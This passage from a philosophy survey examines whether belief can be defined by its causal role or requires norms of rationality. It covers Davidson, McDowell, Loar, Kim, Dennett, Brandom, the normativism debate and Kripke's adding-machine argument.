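Jackman explains the other two steps in *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* with an imaginary "cerebroscope", a device that shows anyone's brain states in as much detail as one likes. Suppose researchers find that everyone they examine who is in a certain brain state believes that rhubarb is nourishing. The device then finds this state in a man who has just seen rhubarb make his family ill, who warns his neighbours about it and who has thrown his own away. On Davidson's view, we should not say that he believes rhubarb is nourishing, because everything else he thinks and does would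 then make no sense. But what he thinks and does about rhubarb gives us no reason to doubt the reading of his brain. The brain state can therefore be present without the belief, much as a chess piece carved in a different shape can be a rook without being a small wooden tower.

The rhubarb case counts against a law linking the belief with one type of brain state. Most functionalists don't believe in such a law either, because they think different brain states could play the same role. They can add that in this man the state has stopped playing the belief's role, since it no longer leads him to eat rhubarb or recommend it. To refute them, Davidson's followers need to show that the belief could also exist without its causal role, or the role without the belief.

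Davidson thought that every mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event. When Ada notices the umbrella and this makes her arm move, he argued, some strict law must cover the two events. No strict law is stated in mental terms, so the law must describe both events in physical terms, and her noticing the umbrella is therefore a physical event. He called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because it counts these mental events as physical, and "anomalous" because no strict laws apply to them when they are described as mental. So he agreed with functionalists that beliefs have causes and effects, but they disagreed about whether those causes and effects are enough to say what a belief is.

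### Charity and the number of possible interpretations

Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter tries to interpret a person as "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought that interpreters have no choice about this, although the word "charity" suggests generosity.

Suppose Ada says "It's going to rain" and picks up her umbrella. The obvious interpretation is that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. But her words and actions fit just as well with the interpretation that she expects sunshine, uses "rain" to mean sunshine, wants to get wet, and regularly does whatever she thinks will frustrate her wishes. If she later complains about her wet shoes, an interpreter can keep this second interpretation by changing what she means by "wet" or supposing another mistake in her reasoning. People can be wrong in indefinitely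 many ways, so if an interpreter may suppose that someone is wrong about nearly everything, indefinitely many interpretations will fit. Davidson concluded that we would then have no grounds for attributing any particular belief to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* calls this the "too many possible interpretations" problem and points out that the argument allows for isolated mistakes. Ada can be wrong about the weather, but we can identify her mistake only because we take most of her other beliefs to be sensible.

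Philosophers disagree about how much charity this requires. On a strong reading, an interpreter should attribute beliefs to Ada that match the interpreter's own as far as possible. Richard Grandy proposed a weaker principle in 1973, on which the interpreter should avoid attributing mistakes that nobody could explain. If Ada slept through the forecast and has no windows, the weaker principle lets the interpreter say that she expects sunshine on a day when everyone else expects rain. This seems closer to what people do, and it still excludes the interpretation on which "rain" means sunshine.

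Davidson argues from what an interpreter could justifiably say about Ada to a claim about what it takes to have beliefs. Someone could object that Ada might have thoughts no interpreter could work out. To rule this out, Davidson must also assume that an interpreter could in principle establish all the facts about belief.

A functionalist can object that an interpreter who could see Ada's internal states as well as her behaviour would have fewer interpretations to choose from. Davidson replied that no physical facts could settle the choice, including facts about what is inside her head. This is plausible if it means that a list of physical facts doesn't by itself specify what anything means. Swapping "rain" and "snow" in Loar's index raised the same difficulty. But Lewis, who also wanted to know how physical facts determine what people believe, included a principle of charity in his functionalist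 theory to answer that question. The need for charity therefore counts against functionalism only if nobody can restate the charitable standard in causal terms.

Davidson thought that several interpretations might remain even after applying the principle of charity to exclude the wild ones, an idea he took from W. V. Quine's work on translation. His argument didn't depend on it, and in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, McDowell (1998) regretted that Davidson had mentioned it. The idea suggests that there is no fact of the matter about what people think, whereas McDowell holds that making sense of people is one way of finding out how things are.

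### McDowell's attack on Loar

Loar accepted weak conditions of rationality and treated them as causal conditions on physical states. Jackman counts fifteen such conditions in Loar's theory. One is that someone who believes that neither *p* nor *q* is true does not believe *p* and does not believe *q*.

McDowell replied to Loar in "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985), which Brink (2012) quotes at length in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*. McDowell objected that Loar had found a physical counterpart for the wrong thing. Loar's conditions are so weak that, as Loar himself said, people could satisfy them without even rudimentary skill at inference. Davidson's ideal includes everything that follows from a person's beliefs, whether or not the person can see that it follows. McDowell thought that no system of physically described states could match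 this whole structure. He said there is something like a proof of this for logic, because no mechanical test can determine in general whether an argument is valid.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did prove that no procedure can determine, for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it is valid. But Kurt Gödel had already shown that a short list of rules is enough to derive every valid conclusion in this logic. A machine that applied those rules systematically would eventually find a proof of any valid argument, though it might run for ever on an invalid one. So the standard of validity in first-order logic can be written down in full even though no machine can apply it to every case. Church and Turing's result shows that no physical system could judge validity perfectly, but people don't judge it perfectly either. McDowell's claim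 is better supported if it concerns stronger logics, for which no list of rules is complete, or the parts of reasoning that aren't logic.

McDowell's more general objection is about explanation. Suppose Ada believes that it will be wet and windy, and we use this to explain her belief that it will be wet. On Loar's theory, we can say that minds with the first belief also have the second. According to McDowell, this omits the fact that the second belief follows from the first, which is what makes the explanation work. An explanation by reasons shows that someone thinks or acts roughly as she ought to, whereas a scientific explanation presents an event "as a particular instance of how things generally tend to happen". McDowell thinks that taking a pattern of physical events to be the pattern of reason is a mistake like deriving values from facts.

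In his 1998 paper, McDowell explained why this is more than a point about how beliefs depend on one another. Both kinds of explanation fit things into a pattern, but one pattern consists of regularities and the other is the life of an agent who tries to live up to an ideal. Biological concepts may also be interdependent, but we can understand what livers are without asking what a liver has good reason to do.

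### Why the ideal might be uncodifiable

McDowell added that our grasp of the ideal may always need correcting. We may come to understand a puzzling action only by changing our view of what is reasonable. For example, an observer might think that a sensible person always has some reason for preferring the option she chooses, and so think a goalkeeper foolish for deciding by chance which way to dive for each penalty. A game theorist then explains that penalty takers could exploit any pattern in her dives. The observer now understands the goalkeeper because he has learned that choosing at random can be reasonable, not because he has learned a new fact about her.

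If corrections like this are always possible, no list of rational principles is final. McDowell had made a similar point about ethics in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He argued that anyone who mechanically follows a moral code, however carefully written, will eventually do something wrong that the code permits. Following Wittgenstein, he thought that people go on reasoning in the same way because they share a form of life, not because of a rule they could all state. In a 1985 paper that Brink discusses, Davidson also denied that there was any definite list of basic principles of rationality.

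McDowell's version faces two difficulties. First, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when we finally understand a puzzling person, the most likely explanation is that we have learned something new about her or her circumstances. Davidson wrote only about new evidence of this kind, which an interpreter can judge by unchanging standards. Second, the goalkeeper case shows that standards sometimes change as well, but game theorists have since written the correction down. A functionalist could add it to the list, and McDowell would have to say that another correction may always come.

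The other difficulty is that an ideal far beyond anyone's grasp is less plausibly part of what makes us believers. Davidson's argument from charity requires that people mostly think as they ought to. If the true standards of reason were largely unknown to us, our thoughts might seldom conform to them. McDowell says explanations by reasons show people to be at least approximately as they ought to be, but he gives no argument that the gap between ideal and actual thinking must stay small.

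William Child offered a version in 1993 that doesn't depend on an unknown ideal. People have no fixed set of ends for every choice. Ada cares about staying dry on most days, but at her sister's wedding she may care much more about keeping a scuffed umbrella out of the photographs. People also have no fixed set of values for deciding what to believe. A scientist choosing between two theories may want simplicity, wide scope and consistency with other theories, and nothing settles in advance how much each should count. Child concluded that principles about what people will think or do are rules of thumb, which apply to a particular case only with a lot of further detail about the circumstances.

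Laws about physical events need detail too. A struck match lights if it is dry, if there is enough oxygen, and if many other conditions hold, yet nobody infers that physical laws can't cover fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that changing ends can be treated like the dampness of the match, by including in the law whatever ends a person has at the time. Child would need to explain why a law can't include the context even in principle, and complexity alone doesn't explain that.

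Conflicts between rational principles might make it impossible to state those principles without qualification. People ought to check their reasoning, consider all their evidence, change as few of their beliefs as they can when something surprises them, and act on everything relevant. Nobody has time to do all of this. If Ada has two minutes to catch her bus, she can look up the forecast or make sure she has her keys, and either way she neglects something she had reason to do. Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that it can even be more rational to act against one's considered judgement than to follow it, because the judgement may itself be mistaken. If no ranking determines which principle should give way in each case, then every principle holds only other things being equal, and no list of principles can remove that qualification. Davidson's writings offer support both for and against such a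 ranking. He thought that no list of the principles could be complete, but his work on decision theory suggests that, ideally, they would not conflict.

### What people ought to think and what they will think

It might be possible to predict what people will think even if the principles of reason can't be codified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to McDowell. Suppose no rule determines whether Ada ought to look up the forecast or check for her keys. She will still do one or the other, and the state of her brain may settle which. If McDowell is right, any rational principle of the form "someone with beliefs *M1* and *M2* ought to believe *M3*" may have counterexamples, in which someone has the first two beliefs but ought not to have the third. A psychophysical law would have the form "someone with beliefs *M1* and *M2*, in physical condition *P1*, *will* believe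 *M3*". A counterexample to the principle is not a counterexample to the law, since people don't always believe what they ought to.

McDowell's best answer is that the standards of reason also help to determine which belief Ada has. A law might predict the state of her brain and every movement of her arm, but to predict a belief it must also determine whether that state counts as expecting rain. If this depends on what makes the best sense of her, and our view of what makes sense may need correcting, then a correct law about her brain could still fail to determine what she believes. Whether this answer works depends on how closely beliefs must meet the standards of reason. If a person can fall well short of them and still have the belief, a correction to the standards won't usually change what she believes.

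Jackman turns this into a dilemma for Davidson. In one sense, being rational means drawing all the consequences of one's beliefs, keeping them consistent, following the evidence and wanting the right things. A physical theory may be unable to capture this standard, but people constantly fall short of it and we attribute beliefs to them anyway. If the cerebroscope indicated a belief that conflicted with some remote consequence of a person's other beliefs, we would have little reason to reject the reading. In a weaker sense, being rational means making only the inferences that every mind makes. We might well reject a reading that conflicted with this weaker standard. But Loar's fifteen conditions could capture the standard, and a cerebroscope built to detect functional states that met those conditions would never produce such a reading. Jackman concludes that no single standard of rationality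 both constrains every attribution of belief and demands too much for a physical theory to capture.

The dilemma is a serious problem for an argument against strict laws, because that argument requires us to adjust attributions to the ideal whenever the two conflict. It is less serious for the claim that reason defines belief. McDowell can say that a belief must be part of a life that is on the whole intelligible by demanding standards, even if not every belief meets them. Functionalists need more than the weaker standard. To tell one belief from another, they must add conditions on inference, which moves them towards the standard that physical theory may be unable to capture.

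### Kim's reconstruction

Jaegwon Kim thought Davidson's remarks about different kinds of evidence contained something closer to a proof, which Kim set out in 1985. Let *M1* be the state of believing that it will rain and that rain would mean cancelling the picnic, and let *M2* be the state of believing that the picnic is off. According to Kim, if we attribute *M1* to someone, we must also attribute *M2*, and this holds in every possible world. Kim then supposes that there are bridge laws, strict laws linking each mental state with a physical one.

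1. Necessarily, anyone in *M1* is in *M2*.
2. A person is in *M1* if and only if she is in physical state *P1*, and in *M2* if and only if she is in *P2*.
3. So anyone in *P1* is in *P2*.

The last line is a physical law, and physical laws could have been different. We could also derive the first line from the last by substituting one pair of terms for the other. A contingent law would then explain a necessary principle of reason. If we instead derived the last line from the first, a principle of reason would make a law of nature necessary. Kim found both results unacceptable and blamed the bridge laws.

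It isn't clear that the substitution is legitimate. Necessarily, every bachelor is unmarried, but if the bachelors in a building happen to be exactly the people who live on the top floor, it doesn't follow that, necessarily, everyone who lives on the top floor is unmarried. A bridge law is more than a coincidence, but if it could have been false, the same doubt arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davidson could not have used Kim's first premise, because he denied that there are strict laws connecting one mental state with another. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument could therefore reject that premise and keep the bridge laws. If Kim's premise is only about what people ought to believe, as he might reply, then it doesn't imply that anyone in *M1* is in *M2*, and nothing about brains follows from it.

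A weaker premise avoids some of these problems. Perhaps it is necessary only that people in *M1* are in *M2* other things being equal. Steven Yalowitz objected in 1997 that the argument then fails, because a principle with exceptions no longer constrains the physical world. According to the encyclopedia's entry, however, a principle can have exceptions without being contingent. It might hold, exceptions included, in every possible world, whereas the corresponding physical generalisation would be false in some worlds. The entry describes this version as promising, but leaves the doubts about substitution and explanation open because they are too complex to settle there.

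Functionalists can reply that, contrary to what Kim supposes, they don't link beliefs to physical states by contingent laws. If a functionalist's definition of belief includes the principle that people in *M1* tend to be in *M2*, the principle is true by definition. Something whose states didn't follow it, or enough other principles like it, would have no beliefs. The only contingent matters are which brain states follow it and whether any do. This explains why the principle is necessary without making any law of physics necessary. Functionalists can give the same reply to McDowell's complaint that Loar's theory left the logical conditions as brute facts about how minds work. McDowell can still ask why the definition includes these principles and not others. If the answer is that they are the reasonable ones, the functionalist has appealed to reason in defining belief.

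### Idealised descriptions and causal mirrors

Functionalists who treat their principles as idealised descriptions can answer that the definition includes them because they describe how people think when nothing interferes. They usually compare the principles to Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant if the temperature does. Real gases depart from the law, especially at high pressure, because molecules take up room and attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added terms for both effects, and his equation fits real gases better. A functionalist can hope to improve "people who believe *p* and believe that if *p* then *q* tend to believe *q*" in the same way. People fail to draw such conclusions when they are tired, when the two beliefs don't come to mind together, or when the argument has too many steps, so the theory needs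 terms for these factors.

Davidson called generalisations like Boyle's law homonomic, meaning that one can sharpen them indefinitely with more concepts of the same kind. Generalisations about the mind are heteronomic, because sharpening them requires a different vocabulary. Too many things that aren't mental, such as a blow on the head, affect the mind. But he supposed that most practical knowledge, and most of science, is heteronomic too. A geologist's account of a landslide may have to mention a passing lorry, but one can still define a landslide by what happens in it.

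McDowell can point out that when a gas departs from Boyle's law, the law needs correcting, but when Ada departs from a norm of reason, it is Ada who needs correcting. The functionalist can accept this and reply that one principle describes how people usually think, another says how they ought to think, and only the first belongs in the definition. But the two principles could differ. If people who were rested, attentive and had plenty of time still made a certain mistake, an idealised description of their thinking would include it, but no norm of reason would. To exclude the mistake, the functionalist would have to add "thinking clearly" to the ideal conditions, which would bring the norm back into the definition. If the functionalist includes the mistake, they must give up the claim that the definition agrees with reason, though not the claim that it defines belief.

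The accounts of Fodor (1990) and Rey (1997), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, need only a rough match between causal relations and rational norms. Suppose investigators suspect that three of Ada's internal states are the beliefs that it will rain, that rain would mean cancelling the picnic, and that the picnic is off. They predict that the first two will together tend to cause the third, that a clear sky will tend to end the first, and that the third will stop her making sandwiches. If hundreds of predictions like these succeed, the investigators have good evidence for their interpretation. They use logic to decide which causal relations to look for, but their predictions succeed only if those relations exist.

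McDowell could reply that a causal relation can match a rational one in the wrong way. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the man's weight and believes that shaking the rope would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake, and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, yet he didn't act on that reason. To act for a reason, then, the reason must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is. If he was right, functionalists will have difficulty defining intentional action. They will have less difficulty defining belief, because causes that work through panic are unusual and a definition of belief need only describe typical effects.

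Functionalists have a harder time saying how rough the mirroring may be. Ada can overlook a remote consequence of her beliefs and still hold them, but if she never drew even obvious conclusions from the belief that it will rain, we would doubt that she had it. A functionalist must distinguish the failures that matter from those that don't. They might measure how quickly and how often people draw each conclusion. This is a causal standard, but it makes the definition of belief depend on what happens to be easy for human beings. A rationalist can say instead that a failure matters when it leaves us unable to make sense of the person, but this appeals to reason, which the functionalist wants to avoid.

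### Rough laws and the remaining disagreement

Functionalist definitions don't usually contain strict laws. Ada's belief *tends* to make her take an umbrella, and Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold. Davidson accepted that such rough generalisations exist and that they support explanations of what particular people do. Even if he proved that no strict laws link beliefs with physical states, a functionalist who relies only on rough generalisations could accept the proof.

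In his later writings Davidson suggested a different reason why there are no strict laws about beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to say that mental concepts are defined partly by causes and effects, and that strict laws don't use concepts of that kind. If both claims are true, there can be no strict laws about beliefs, and we can conclude this without mentioning reason. But the first claim is close to functionalism. On this argument, then, there are no strict laws about beliefs because belief is defined causally, so their absence can't be an objection to defining it that way.

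Brink argues that such considerations miss what Davidson thought was special about the mind. Physicists who describe a landslide particle by particle are still explaining the landslide, but on Davidson's view, if they describe Ada's brain that way, they have changed the subject, because what she had reason to think has no bearing on what they include in the description. This may be true of descriptions in the language of physics. Functionalists, however, describe states that respond to evidence, combine with desires and lead to suitable actions, and they say the word "belief" has always referred to such states. Whether they too have changed the subject depends on McDowell's claim that reasons explain only by showing that people think as they ought to. If he is right, even a complete account of Ada's tendencies leaves something out.

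McDowell doesn't claim to have proved that no scientific account could include this. In *The Two Natures*, Macdonald suggested to him that biology already contains norms. Eyes are for seeing, and an eye that can't see is defective, because seeing helped earlier eyes survive and be copied. Learning by reward and punishment similarly selects some habits over others, and so produces its own norms, which may conflict with those of natural selection. Macdonald therefore asked McDowell to show why the norms of reason couldn't come from a history of selection like these.

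McDowell replied to Macdonald that he had no such burden. He would owe this proof only if we ought to assume that science can explain everything natural until we learn otherwise, and he thought that assumption rested only on "a bare faith in the universal scope of the natural sciences". He preferred to start from the older view that people are unlike other animals because they are free to respond to reasons. He also rejected Davidson's claim that physical laws cover every such response as an event. He was content to say that some events in nature fall under natural laws, but that those in which people exercise their freedom do not.

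Functionalists have a reason for their project that doesn't depend on faith in science. Ada's expectation of rain makes her arm move, and her arm is made of muscle and bone that physiologists can study. If her taking the umbrella falls under no natural law, someone needs to explain how it fits with the nerve impulses and muscle contractions that do. McDowell acknowledged that this is a good question and that his view leaves it open.

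## Views that define the role of belief by reasons

Some philosophers agree with the functionalists that a state is a belief because of its role, but they think, with McDowell, that nobody can describe that role without saying what is a reason for what. Interpretationists hold that Ada expects rain if someone who makes rational sense of her behaviour could correctly interpret her as expecting it. Normative functionalists hold that she expects rain if she is in a state that commits or entitles her to certain conclusions and actions.

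### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the intentional stance, has four steps and is useful when neither of the others is practical.

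1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

Dennett's working rule for the second step is to attribute to the agent every truth that its experience has made available and that is relevant to its interests. Suppose Ada has heard the forecast and passed a notice about the bus strike. Both matter to someone who wants to arrive at work dry, so the interpreter attributes both beliefs to her and predicts that she will take her umbrella. She has also passed forty lamp posts, but the interpreter doesn't attribute a belief about their number to her, because it doesn't interest her. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. Ada might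 wrongly believe that the buses are running because she correctly believes that her brother told her so and that he is usually well informed.

The rule picks out the belief about the strike without anyone having to list it among the mediating states, but it relies on the notions of relevance and of what Ada ought to believe.

On Dennett's view, being a believer is just being a system for which the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions. Ada believes that it will rain if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that belief. This definition may seem to count too many things as believers, since a lectern does exactly what it ought to do if it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by using the strategy.

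Dennett's view may also seem to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance, since Martians who could calculate the path of every particle could predict what a stockbroker will do without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When the stockbroker orders 500 shares, they could predict the movements of his fingers on the telephone, but they might not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

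Dennett's method of interpreting people by assuming they are rational sometimes works badly, such as when they deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things. He thinks that in those cases there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, much as there may be no fact about which program a broken computer is running.

### Beliefs for limited reasoners

Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply, and then drops some of these beliefs as necessary. Jago (2006) argues in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that this credits people with beliefs they don't have. A chess player knows the rules and can see the board, so his experience makes available to him a winning series of moves, which is relevant to his interests. Dennett's rule implies that he knows these moves will win, and so will play them. But he can look only a few moves ahead,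 and he loses. The rule would also predict high marks for almost every student in a first-year logic exam, and it implies that anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory believes all its theorems.

Jago thinks we can use perfect rationality to work out what people are committed to, which is more than they believe. If Ada judges that it will rain, and that rain would mean cancelling the picnic, she is committed to the conclusion that the picnic is cancelled. If she denies that conclusion, we can show her her mistake. But she may not have drawn it yet. On Jago's account, people believe at least what they have judged to be true and at most what they are committed to.

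The right place between these limits is hard to find by revising downwards. An interpreter might assign each person a level of logical skill, but a logician who has proved a difficult theorem may have trouble with an easy consequence of it. The interpreter might instead keep only the implications the person is aware of. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, who proposed this kind of filter, noted that people don't always treat "A and B" as the same as "B and A", so awareness need not follow any logical rule. Jago objects that whatever tells us what someone is aware of could then tell us directly what she believes. He prefers to start from a small set of beliefs and add only what the person could infer with limited time and memory.

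Dennett can accept much of this. He defines a person's beliefs by the most predictive interpretation, and an interpretation that predicts full marks for every student predicts badly. He also claims only that the intentional stance narrows the many legal moves in a chess position to perhaps half a dozen likely ones. But psychologists can measure how far ahead a player can look. If interpreters relied on enough facts like this, they would be using an idealised description of human thinking, as a functionalist does. What people ought to believe would then be a useful first guess at what they do believe, and it would no longer be clear that reason belongs in the definition of belief.

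### Curry's two kinds of belief

In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a form of functionalism that defines beliefs by how people respond to situations, regardless of their internal mechanisms. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, objects that this theory still needs a rule for deciding which responses count. For example, Delia believes that her mug contains hot coffee. She is disposed to blow on it, and also to sneeze when she puts it down beside a vase of daisies. The rule must include the blowing and exclude the sneezing.

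Delia, her three-year-old son and the barista share a belief about a mug of coffee. Curry thinks they share it because each has dispositions that fit the model people use when they ascribe that belief to one another. He doesn't explain it by a shared inner state, because he doubts that their minds represent the coffee in the same way. The son thinks any drinking vessel is a mug, and the barista knows the coffee's exact temperature and where the beans came from.

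Curry therefore separates *attitudes of belief*, which people ascribe to each other in everyday life, from *cognitive states of belief*, which some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He compares attitudes of belief to colours. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress became famous because about 60% of people saw it as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black. Curry thinks both groups were right, because a colour is partly a relation between a thing and whoever sees it.

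Curry argues that beliefs can vary with the observer in the same way. In his example, adapted from Dennett, Brown thinks that Ella believes she ought to end her life. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, so he attributes other beliefs to her to explain her words and behaviour. Both men know all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well. Curry concludes that Ella has the belief relative to Brown but not relative to Jones.

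If Curry is right to distinguish two kinds of belief, psychofunctionalists may be describing one and rationalists the other. But his rule for which responses count as part of a belief has little to do with reason. Blowing on the coffee is part of Delia's belief because our models include it, and even a model as strange as Jones's can determine what someone believes. His relativism also makes disagreement puzzling, because Jones thinks Brown has made a mistake about Ella, and Curry has to say that neither of them has. Curry points out that others can accept the distinction without the relativism. They could say, with Davidson, that the principle of charity determines whether Brown or Jones is right, but the definition would then appeal to reason again.

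### Commitments and entitlements

Wilfrid Sellars was an early source of both functionalism and normative functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the nature of a thought depends partly on its role in the scientific explanation of behaviour and partly on what he called the "logic" of the concepts involved. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he described how people move from the world into language, from one sentence to another, and from language into action. Someone who sees rain and says "It's raining", for example, moves from the world into language. These moves correspond to a functionalist's inputs, internal relations and outputs, but Sellars thought they were also governed by rules that make them correct or incorrect.

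This seems to start a regress, since a child who had to understand the rules before learning a language would need another language to understand them in. Sellars answered that some rules concern how things ought to be, not what anyone ought to do. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, although a clock can't follow a rule. Similarly, a child ought to say "rain" when it rains, and adults who understand the rule correct her until she does.

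Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). When Ada says that it will rain, she takes on a commitment, and the people she talks to keep track of what else it commits her to and whether she is entitled to it. She is also committed to the claim that something will fall from the sky. If she has heard the forecast, she is entitled to what she said, and therefore to expect wet pavements unless she learns of something that would keep them dry. Brandom calls two claims *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as Ada's commitment to rain rules out entitlement to the claim that the day will be dry.

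He defines entailment in terms of incompatibility. A claim *p* entails a claim *q* if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. For example, "It will rain" entails "Something will fall from the sky" because any claim incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. The reverse doesn't hold, because "Only snow will fall" is incompatible with "It will rain" but not with "Something will fall from the sky".

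Brandom avoids Dennett's difficulty with the logic student because he thinks the word "belief" covers both what people would acknowledge and what they are committed to without knowing it. He prefers to talk about commitments. But his view excludes many apparent believers. On his view, a parrot that squawks "rain" whenever it rains has no belief about the weather, because it commits itself to nothing. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, explains that Brandom wants an account of concepts that sets rationality apart from what animals and machines can do, and that he follows Sellars in thinking that having a concept means having mastered the use of a word. A dog that waits at the door at five o'clock would then have no belief that its owner is coming home. Temple argues that we can explain what is distinctive about rationality without holding that concepts require language.

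Rational role may also fail to settle what a belief is about, as Loar's conditions did. David Chalmers points out in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that one can often rearrange the contents of a thinker's representations without changing their rational or inferential roles. Sellars's moves between language and the world would rule out some rearrangements, since a child who said "snow" in a shower would be making a mistake. Chalmers thinks that causal theories are promising for concepts close to perception and inferential theories for concepts such as democracy, but that neither kind of theory works for every concept.

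If the norms exist because people treat claims as correct or incorrect, a functionalist may hope to describe this in causal terms. Brandom replies that people can be wrong to treat a claim as correct, so the norms are not just what people are disposed to accept. This keeps his view distinct from functionalism, but he then explains norms only by other norms.

### Wedgwood, Zangwill and Rey

Other philosophers claim more directly that being subject to norms is part of the essence of belief. McHugh and Whiting call this view normativism in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, and distinguish it from a claim about the concept of belief. People had the concept of water long before anyone discovered that water is H2O, and they might likewise have the concept of belief without realising that norms are part of belief's nature.

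Nick Zangwill thinks that being subject to certain norms is enough to make someone a believer, while Ralph Wedgwood thinks that a believer must also have some disposition to conform to them. On Zangwill's view, if Ada believes that it will rain and that rain would mean cancelling the picnic, she ought not to go on believing that the picnic will take place, even if she has no tendency to change her mind. His norms concern how attitudes should relate to one another, so he doesn't rely on the idea that beliefs ought to be true. But he needs to explain why Ada's state is subject to these norms and a stone's state is not. If the explanation is that Ada is disposed to think in certain ways, his view comes close to Wedgwood's.

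Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, and Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, debated whether psychologists need norms of rationality. Rey took normativism to imply that an adequate theory of states like belief involves values in a way that the natural sciences do not. He argued that philosophers have no unified account of what rationality requires, so normativists can't say which standard believers must meet. Psychologists also use attitudes to explain actions that people have no good reason for. Someone who kicks a car because it won't start is angry and believes that it won't start, but doesn't believe that kicking it will help.

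Rey accepted that having certain thoughts may require making certain inferences. For example, someone who saw no connection between being a bachelor and being unmarried might be said to lack the concept of a bachelor. But Rey explained this requirement by the meaning of the concept, not by a norm. In a thesis that Rey supervised, Rives (2005) argued that the inferences people make help determine what concepts they have, but that concepts have no essential connection with rationality.

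Wedgwood replied that the rational dispositions essential to belief hold only other things being equal. If Ada is too tired or upset to draw an obvious conclusion, she still has the disposition to draw it, but something has interfered. He thought philosophers could identify these dispositions by reflection, while psychologists investigate the mechanisms that produce them in humans. Psychologists could then do their work without appealing to norms, even though norms partly define the states they study.

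Wedgwood's reply requires a way to recognise interference. If "interference" means anything that makes people reason badly, every mistake would be a case of it, and no experiment could count against his view. Rey faces a related problem, because he distinguishes the concepts people have from how well they use them. In *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Gibson (2010) tries to challenge normativism by appealing to mental modules (specialised parts of the mind) that are so irrational that the principle of charity would not apply to them. A normativist could deny that such modules have beliefs. Gibson would then need evidence for their beliefs that doesn't depend on making sense of what the modules do.

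Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "The Normativity of Meaning and Content", traces normativism to a long tradition of treating language as a matter of convention. They raise other doubts about normativism in "Against Content Normativity" (2009). They argue that calling Ada's belief correct if it rains doesn't imply that she ought to have it, since "correct" may just mean true. They add that the rule "believe that it will rain only if it will rain" could not guide her, because she would have to form a belief about the weather before she could apply it. And if nobody can follow a rule without beliefs about what it requires, rule-following can't explain how beliefs get their content. These arguments work best against views on which believers follow norms. They have less force against Zangwill's view, on which norms apply even to people who may never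 follow them.

### Kripke's adding machine

Wedgwood's appeal to interference depends on a difference between a mind working properly and one malfunctioning. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that a machine's causal dispositions can't determine whether it is working properly, because a machine may malfunction and so its dispositions don't determine which program it is running.

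Suppose an adding machine takes two whole numbers below 1,000. It gives the right answer whenever their sum is below 1,000. Above that, a wire overheats and the machine loses the thousand, so 600 + 700 gives 300. We could say that its program is addition and that the wire makes it go wrong. But we could also say that it is correctly calculating another function, ⊕:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* + *y* is less than 1,000, and *x* + *y* − 1,000 otherwise.

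Both descriptions fit everything the machine does and would do. They differ only on whether 300 is a mistake. If the program is addition, the machine should have displayed 1,300, but if it is ⊕, the overheating wire is part of how the machine normally works. A complete description of the wires doesn't determine whether the program is addition or ⊕.

Asking what the machine would do under ideal conditions doesn't help. With a better wire it would display 1,300, but we count the new wire as a repair only if we already think the machine is supposed to add. We also can't go by what such machines typically do, since every machine from the factory might have the same fault. Lewis could say that addition is a more natural function than ⊕, but a clock also starts again from the beginning when it adds, so that five hours after nine is two o'clock, and it isn't broken.

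Kripke thought malfunction was a problem for functionalism. When Ada sees a black sky and does not expect rain, a functionalist may say that her beliefs about clouds have failed to have their usual effect. But one could also say that she has slightly different beliefs, which have exactly the effects they should. If a definition of belief allows for malfunction, it needs a standard for when beliefs are working properly.

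A functionalist could try to account for mistakes without appealing to reason. Båve (2020) proposes that someone has a concept if certain conditionals about her are true often enough over a period. This handles occasional mistakes well. An adding machine that left a thousand out of its answer to a large sum once a year would still be adding. But if it did so for every large sum, then to count it as adding, the functionalist would need conditionals about something other than its answers to large sums. Dennett might accept that there is no fact about which program the machine is running, but that is easier to accept about a faulty calculator than about everyone who makes a systematic mistake.

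### Function as a standard

People usually decide what a calculator ought to display by asking what its designers intended. If the engineers meant it to add, 300 is an error. But intentions are also mental states, so a theory that used them to define belief would first have to explain the engineers' intentions, and no engineer designed Ada in any case.

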